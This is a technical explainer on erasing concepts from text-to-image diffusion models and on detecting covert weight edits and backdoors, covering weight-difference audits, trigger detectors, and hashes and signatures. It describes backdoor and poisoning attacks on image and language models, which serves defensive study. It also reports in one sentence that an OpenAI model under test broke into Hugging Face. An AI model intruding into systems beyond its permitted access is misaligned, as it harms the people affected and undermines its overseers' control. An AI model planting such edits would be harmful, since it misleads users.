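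Distillation trains a faster copy of a model, called the student, which needs only one to four steps per picture. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) tested erasure, mainly of nudity, on fast versions of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The methods included UCE and two trained ones, ESD and EraseAnything. Ziv and Sharif tried erasing the concept before distillation, erasing it afterwards, and transferring the slow model's erasure to the student. Erasure was weaker in the students in every case.

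Distillation and erasure change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so distillation does not simply reverse the erasure. But Ziv and Sharif found that distilled student models are more sensitive to small changes in their weights. Distillation also distorts the direction that ESD's training follows. Their method, which adapts the training to the student, lowered the unsafe rate on FLUX Schnell to 4.6%, compared with at least 16.1% for earlier methods. They also found that running a model with fewer steps produces more unsafe pictures, so the number of steps can affect a test result.

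### Add-on modules

Some forms of erasure leave the original weights unchanged. *OPSD-Erase* trains LoRA adapters in the attention layers. *Concept Corrector* (2025) checks the picture during generation and steers it away from an unwanted concept. BLOCK, described earlier, replaces a layer with a separate network.

An edit stored in an add-on can withstand later training and still be easy to lose. In the comparison by Aladawi and colleagues, Receler, which inserts small adapters, was the most durable method, with neither Van Gogh's style nor golf balls returning after further training. But anyone who has the files can leave out a separate adapter, and a user who loads only the main model file will do so by accident. Permanently adding BA to W prevents this accident, as does a closed-form edit. Neither stops someone from deliberately using the original model if it is public, as Stable Diffusion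 1.4 is.

### What has to last

A changed default only has to hold in normal use, so it doesn't matter that the model can still draw red roses, but a removal has to hold against people who want the content. People who have the weights can deliberately recover an erased concept, and Li and colleagues, who devised the gun test, note that no existing weight edit offers a general guarantee against this. Redirecting a prompt is therefore enough to change a default, but not to promise that a public model can't produce something.

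Li and colleagues recommend checking a model after every adaptation. The person who adapts it may not know about the edit, so the publisher should supply the test prompts, tolerances and a few reference pictures with the model. A closed-form edit takes only seconds, so it is best applied after any fine-tuning or merging. If an earlier edit has partly survived, the gap to the target is smaller and the new edit changes less.

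| Change to the model | What to do |
|---|---|
| New software or newly downloaded files | Generate the reference pictures again from the recorded seeds, to confirm that the edit or add-on has loaded |
| Fine-tuning | Recompute the edit on the new weights and repeat the full test |
| Adding or replacing an adapter | Repeat the full test with the adapter at the strength people will use |
| Merging | Recompute the edit on the merged weights and repeat the full test |
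| Quantisation | Repeat the test with the same seeds, and count the shares again for a demographic edit |
| Distillation or fewer steps | Repeat the full test with new seeds and compare the results with the slower model's |

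## Detecting edits made covertly

TIME is fast, needs no training pictures and barely changes general quality scores, so it is as convenient for manipulating a model as for correcting one. The arithmetic is the same whether the destination prompt asks for blue roses or for one company's product. The person making the edit doesn't need much skill either. In *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026), language models wrote the programs that edited a text-to-image model's weights. The planned release includes the programs but not the edited weights.

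### Changed defaults and triggers

A covert edit is a change to a model's weights that its users don't know about. It may change a default, so that a prompt for a soft drink always produces one brand, a prompt for a president produces one politician, or a prompt for a profession produces a stereotype. Or it may act only on prompts that contain a trigger, a word or phrase the attacker chose. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

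A changed default appears in ordinary images, where it looks like another of the model's tendencies. Few users will ever see a triggered change, which can look obviously wrong, because few will ever type the trigger.

*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) used training data to make models add particular logos to pictures without any trigger. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced a subtle bias into pictures that still matched their prompts. Other studies have implanted triggers, some with closed-form edits to cross-attention.

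Outside research, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a covert edit to an image model's weights. This is not very reassuring, because edits that stay covert go unreported. The nearest evidence comes from *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to screen out add-ons that produce child sexual abuse material. The team collected the descriptions of 63,288 public LoRA adapters for image models. Of the 13,224 with detailed training records, 22 combined a rare trigger word with training that keeps ordinary pictures unchanged, which the team treats as the mark of an overt backdoor. But ordinary DreamBooth training can also combine the two, so even these 22 may not be backdoors.

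### Comparing the weights with the original

An auditor who has the original file can subtract it from the suspect one. The difference for each matrix is ΔW = W′ − W, which is zero wherever the weights are unchanged. The location of the changes can itself reveal a lot about the edit. After a TIME edit of Stable Diffusion 1.4, only the 32 key and value matrices differ. After an EmbEdit edit, only one token's stored vector differs, which identifies the edited word.

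For TIME, the structure of the difference also holds information about the prompts. As derived earlier, an edit changes each matrix by:

ΔW = Σᵢ (vᵢ* − Wcᵢ)cᵢᵀ (λI + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

Each term in the first sum is a column vector times a row vector. Its rows are all multiples of that row vector, so its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most one. Adding n of these terms gives a rank of at most n, and multiplying by another matrix cannot raise it. The rank of ΔW is therefore at most the number of edited embeddings. Tokens whose output already matches the target add nothing to the sum, so they do not count toward this limit.

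To see where the rows lie, write the source embeddings as the columns of a matrix A and the gaps vᵢ* − Wcᵢ as the columns of a matrix R. The change becomes:

ΔW = RAᵀ(λI + AAᵀ)⁻¹

Now Aᵀ(λI + AAᵀ) and (λI + AᵀA)Aᵀ are equal, since both multiply out to λAᵀ + AᵀAAᵀ. Multiplying by the two inverses moves Aᵀ to the right-hand end:

ΔW = R(λI + AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

The rows of Aᵀ are the edited source embeddings, so every row of ΔW is a weighted sum of them.

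For "a pack of roses", the start marker and the first three words have no gap, but "roses" and the 72 end markers do, so the rank is at most 73. Adding TIME's three prompt variants raises the limit to 283. The matrices have 768 columns, but the narrowest have only 320 rows, which already limits their rank to 320, so a limit of 283 is hardly informative there. UCE edits are much easier to recognise because UCE changes one token per concept, which adds at most one to the rank.

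Rounding errors in real files make the difference matrix technically full rank. Auditors therefore use a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size. An edit shows up as a few large pieces, and the rounding errors as tiny ones. Each piece has an input direction, which determines which prompts it affects, and an output direction, which is what it adds.

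To test a candidate prompt, the auditor encodes it and builds the matrix P that projects onto the span of its token embeddings. The share of the difference that the prompt fails to explain is:

‖ΔW(I − P)‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

In the toy edit, the difference is (0.91, 0). The unexplained share is 0 for the source c = (1, 0), 0.36 for the related prompt r and 0.64 for the neighbour p. In a real model, every prompt shares the start marker and has similar padding, so even an unrelated prompt will explain part of the difference. The auditor should compare many candidates rather than rely on a fixed cut-off.

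As shown earlier, TIME is equivalent to multiplying every embedding by one matrix T, so it changes each of the 32 matrices W by W(T − I). An auditor can therefore solve for T by least squares. If a single T fits all the layers, the change has the form of a TIME or UCE edit, and multiplying the embedding of "roses" by T gives the word's embedding after the edit. Comparing that embedding with those of "roses" in phrases such as "blue roses" and "white roses" should then identify the target. This method follows from the algebra but still needs to be tested on real files.

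The closest published test is on language models. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the rank of the weight difference to count the edited facts and its row directions to find their subjects, given a list of candidates that included the right ones. With 100 edits in Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5, this method recovered 94% to 99% of the subjects, while comparing only the two models' outputs recovered 43% to 69%. Comparing outputs worked much better with just ten edits, so reading the weights helps most when many edits overlap.

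Researchers can also decode what an edit adds to a language model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) subtracts a reference model's matrices from the suspect model's, takes the four leading output directions of each difference, and translates them into words. An image model's value matrices have no vocabulary on their output side, so solving for T or looking at pictures is more natural there.

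### What blurs the trace

Preserving other concepts turns the rows away from the edited embeddings without raising the rank. In the toy edit that preserves p exactly, the difference is (1, −0.75), which points in the same direction as r, so the span test would identify the wrong prompt.

With UCE, the auditor can undo the rotation by multiplying ΔW by the preservation matrix C = Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ, as long as the preservation list includes the unit vectors. For the toy edit with unit vectors at full weight, ΔW is (0.45, −0.13), and multiplying by C gives (0.55, 0), which points along c again. Sun and colleagues use the same correction for MEMIT, where C summarises ordinary text and 100 text samples were enough to estimate it. UCE's C depends on a list written by hand, so an outsider would have to guess its contents. Sun and colleagues also show that an editor can add decoys that make the trace point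 to unrelated subjects.

Further training also changes the weights, so the total difference from the original model soon has full rank. An edit may still stand out among the largest components of that difference if it moved the weights more than the training did. Judging this fairly requires comparison with other, harmless fine-tunes of the same original, which show how large and how concentrated such changes normally are. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) takes this approach with language models and needs no examples of tampered models.

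Africa and colleagues predict what an adapter learned to draw by reading its leading output directions, and they found that rounding noise from quantisation hardly affects this method. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a true example scores higher than a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC for distinguishing adapters trained on faces of different ages was 0.992 before rounding to 4 bits and 0.990 after. But they rounded the adapter itself, which is less disruptive than rounding a full weight matrix that already contains a small edit.

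They also hid the subject behind a trigger word in 60 adapters. The AUROC for the subject fell from 1.00 to 0.83, still well above chance. (The paper gives chance as 0.33, but that applies to three-class accuracy.) The method perfectly separated these 60 adapters from 60 ordinary ones, but the hidden-trigger adapters had also trained on extra ordinary pictures, which may account for some of the separation.

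A low-rank difference is not a sign of bad intent, because LoRA produces low-rank changes by design. Nearly half of the surveyed adapters whose rank was known had rank 16. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes an audit for language models in which the weight signal responds to any low-rank edit. An auditor can learn from the weights that someone made an edit and roughly which words it affects, but has to examine the generated images to learn whether the edit corrects a bias or plants one.

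### Without the original weights

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced edits to language models using only the edited weights. They trained part of the model to output the newly inserted answer whenever an edited matrix was in place, using 600 edited matrices as examples. On new edits made with ROME, this method recovered the right answer in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Accuracy was below 3% with AlphaEdit, which confines an edit to directions unused by the knowledge being preserved.

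To reverse an edit, they assumed that it dominates the components of the edited matrix with the largest singular values, and deleted up to 15 of those components. This restored the original next word for 94% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen 2.5. MEMIT edits were harder to reverse, with 55% restored in Qwen 2.5 and 75% in Mistral. AlphaEdit edits required deleting hundreds or even thousands of components, which restored 81% in GPT-2 XL and 64% in Llama 3.

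These results probably overstate how easy it would be to detect edits in image models. ROME writes its new answer into a matrix so strongly that the answer stands out. A TIME edit only reuses outputs of ordinary strength, and it spreads the change over 32 matrices.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) shows how much subtracting the original weights matters. Its method computes the leading singular directions and flags prompts that activate them strongly. On five language models with known backdoors, it flagged every triggered prompt when it used the difference between the suspect and original weights. With the suspect weights alone, it was still perfect on two of the models, but on another it flagged 7% of triggered prompts and 10% of ordinary text.

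The alternative is to compare behaviour. Someone who suspects a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 but has only related models to compare it with, such as version 1.5 or OpenJourney, can give all the models the same plain prompts, count how often each attribute, brand or face appears, and look for prompts where the suspect copy's counts differ from the others. It is better to use several related models than one, because they show how much such models differ for reasons other than covert editing.

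The main difficulty is choosing the prompts. At the speed given earlier, 7.3 seconds per picture, generating 24 pictures for each of 1,000 common nouns takes about two days per model on one graphics card. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 nouns will look suspicious in an untouched model. Retesting those 50 with new seeds should leave two or three false alarms, plus any real differences between the related models.

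An imprecise edit is easier to detect because it also changes the images generated from related prompts. An auditor who tests prompts about tulips may notice a change that was meant only for roses. A careful edit with a good preservation list leaves fewer such clues, and an edit that takes effect only when the prompt contains a trigger may leave none.

### Detectors for triggers

A separate group of tools looks for prompts that contain a trigger. UFID varies the prompt slightly and flags it if the pictures stay nearly the same. This works when the trigger always produces one fixed image, but not when it replaces a single object and the rest of the scene can still vary. T2IShield looks for a token that takes over the other tokens' attention. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that newer attacks reduce these signs, which causes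 the earlier detectors to fail.

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for covert edits using only the prompt and the generated pictures. A vision-language model lists the objects in a picture, and the program compares them with those in the prompt, flagging anything extra or missing. The program then removes correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates new pictures and checks whether the flagged difference persists. Without this second step, BlackMirror raised a false alarm on 93% of clean prompts, because models often add objects the prompt doesn't mention.

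The table gives results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The averages cover eight attack settings, except that GrainPS has results for only four.

| Detector | Needs access to the model's internals | Closed-form edits: triggers caught | Closed-form edits: false alarms | Average: triggers caught | Average: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMirror | No | 86% | 10% | 95% | 15% |
| UFID | No | 67% | 38% | 80% | 49% |
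| GrainPS | Yes | 91% | 17% | 91% | 8% |
| NaviT2I | Yes | 62% | 18% | 85% | 9% |
| T2IShield | Yes | 43% | 73% | 43% | 45% |

BlackMirror reports a false-alarm rate below 5% on such edits in its text, but its results table contradicts this. The sample also seems small. The paper describes 200 prompts per test, but the published rates for closed-form edits match 18 detections among 21 triggered prompts and 3 false alarms among 29 clean ones. With 3 false alarms in 29 prompts, the true rate could be from about 2% to 27%.

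Even the published false-alarm rate would be a problem in daily use. If 100 of 100,000 prompts contain the trigger, a detector that catches 86% of them and wrongly flags 10.3% of the rest raises 86 true alarms and about 10,300 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, also find closed-form edits among the hardest to detect. Their detector, SET, runs inside the model, where it strengthens and weakens the attention scores and measures how much the cross-attention output changes. It flags prompts for which this change differs from that seen with 1,000 clean prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, its AUROC was above 0.99 for three other attacks but 0.83 for closed-form edits. Its accuracy on those edits was 65%, where guessing gives 50%, and a variant of the older Dynamic Attention Analysis reached 73%. Even these figures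 may be too high, because the triggered prompts all concerned one subject while the clean ones were ordinary captions, so a detector could score higher by recognising the subject.

None of these tests includes a changed default, and the designs suggest that most changed defaults would go undetected. SET learns what is normal from the suspect model, so a default that affects ordinary prompts becomes part of its baseline. BlackMirror compares objects, inserted patches and styles with the prompt. It might detect a logo on every cup, but a blue rose or a male chief executive doesn't contradict the prompt. Extending the check to unstated attributes would also flag every unedited default, because unedited defaults persist across prompts as reliably as edited ones.

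Finding an unknown trigger is harder than recognising one in use. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* notes that in a public competition on language models, methods that searched for the triggers recovered about 16% of them, roughly the same as guessing random sentences. A newer method detected 36 of 41 backdoored language models with no false alarms.

### Hashes, signatures and edit logs

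Someone who knows where a file came from has less need to search it for edits. Google (2025) gives this as a reason for signing models, since nobody can inspect weights by eye.

The simplest record is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code. If the hash of a download matches the published hash, the download is the file the published hash came from. A mismatch doesn't show whether someone tampered with the file, because harmless quantisation also changes the hash.

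The hash should also be available somewhere other than the site that hosts the model, because an intruder who can replace a file on a site can usually replace the hash beside it. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many public models.

A digital signature solves that problem, because producing one requires the publisher's secret key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a scheme in which a program lists every file in the model with its hash, so that nobody can swap one file unnoticed. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way, with one signature over the whole list. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. Sharif has proposed signing full-precision and quantised weights,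 in an individual Internet Engineering Task Force draft that is not a standard.

A signature shows who released a model, not that its edits are benign. A publisher can sign a model it has edited to draw only its own products. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) therefore has users decide whom they trust before they check any signature, and withdraw that trust if a signed claim proves false. Google (2023) made a similar point about PoisonGPT, a language model tampered with as a demonstration. Signing would either show that such a file had been altered or identify who signed it.

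Signed records can also cover a model's history. The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels. The first covers the integrity of the files, the second adds the links between a model and those it derives from, and the third adds structured claims that software can check against a policy. OpenSSF, which publishes the format that NVIDIA uses, plans to add details such as training data and model version.

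For closed-form edits, a publisher can also release an edit log with the hash of the original weights, every source and destination prompt, the preserved concepts, λ and the software version. Anyone with the original weights could then recompute the edit in seconds and subtract the result from the released model. The last digits may vary between computers, so the check should allow small differences rather than require matching hashes. Fine-tuning is much harder to verify this way because repeating it requires the training data and far more computation.

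| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one that the hash came from | Who made the file and what it does |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed these files | Whether they contain a harmful edit |
| Signed history | Which earlier model the publisher names as the source | Whether that is true, and what changed in between |
| Edit log, recomputed | The listed edits account for the whole difference from the original | Whether those edits are benign, and whether the original was clean |

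Readers can also use the log to challenge the edits. They can see that "physician" now leans towards "female physician", or that a drink now leans towards a brand, and can test related prompts. But a covert edit already in the original weights would cancel out in the subtraction, so the log would not reveal it.
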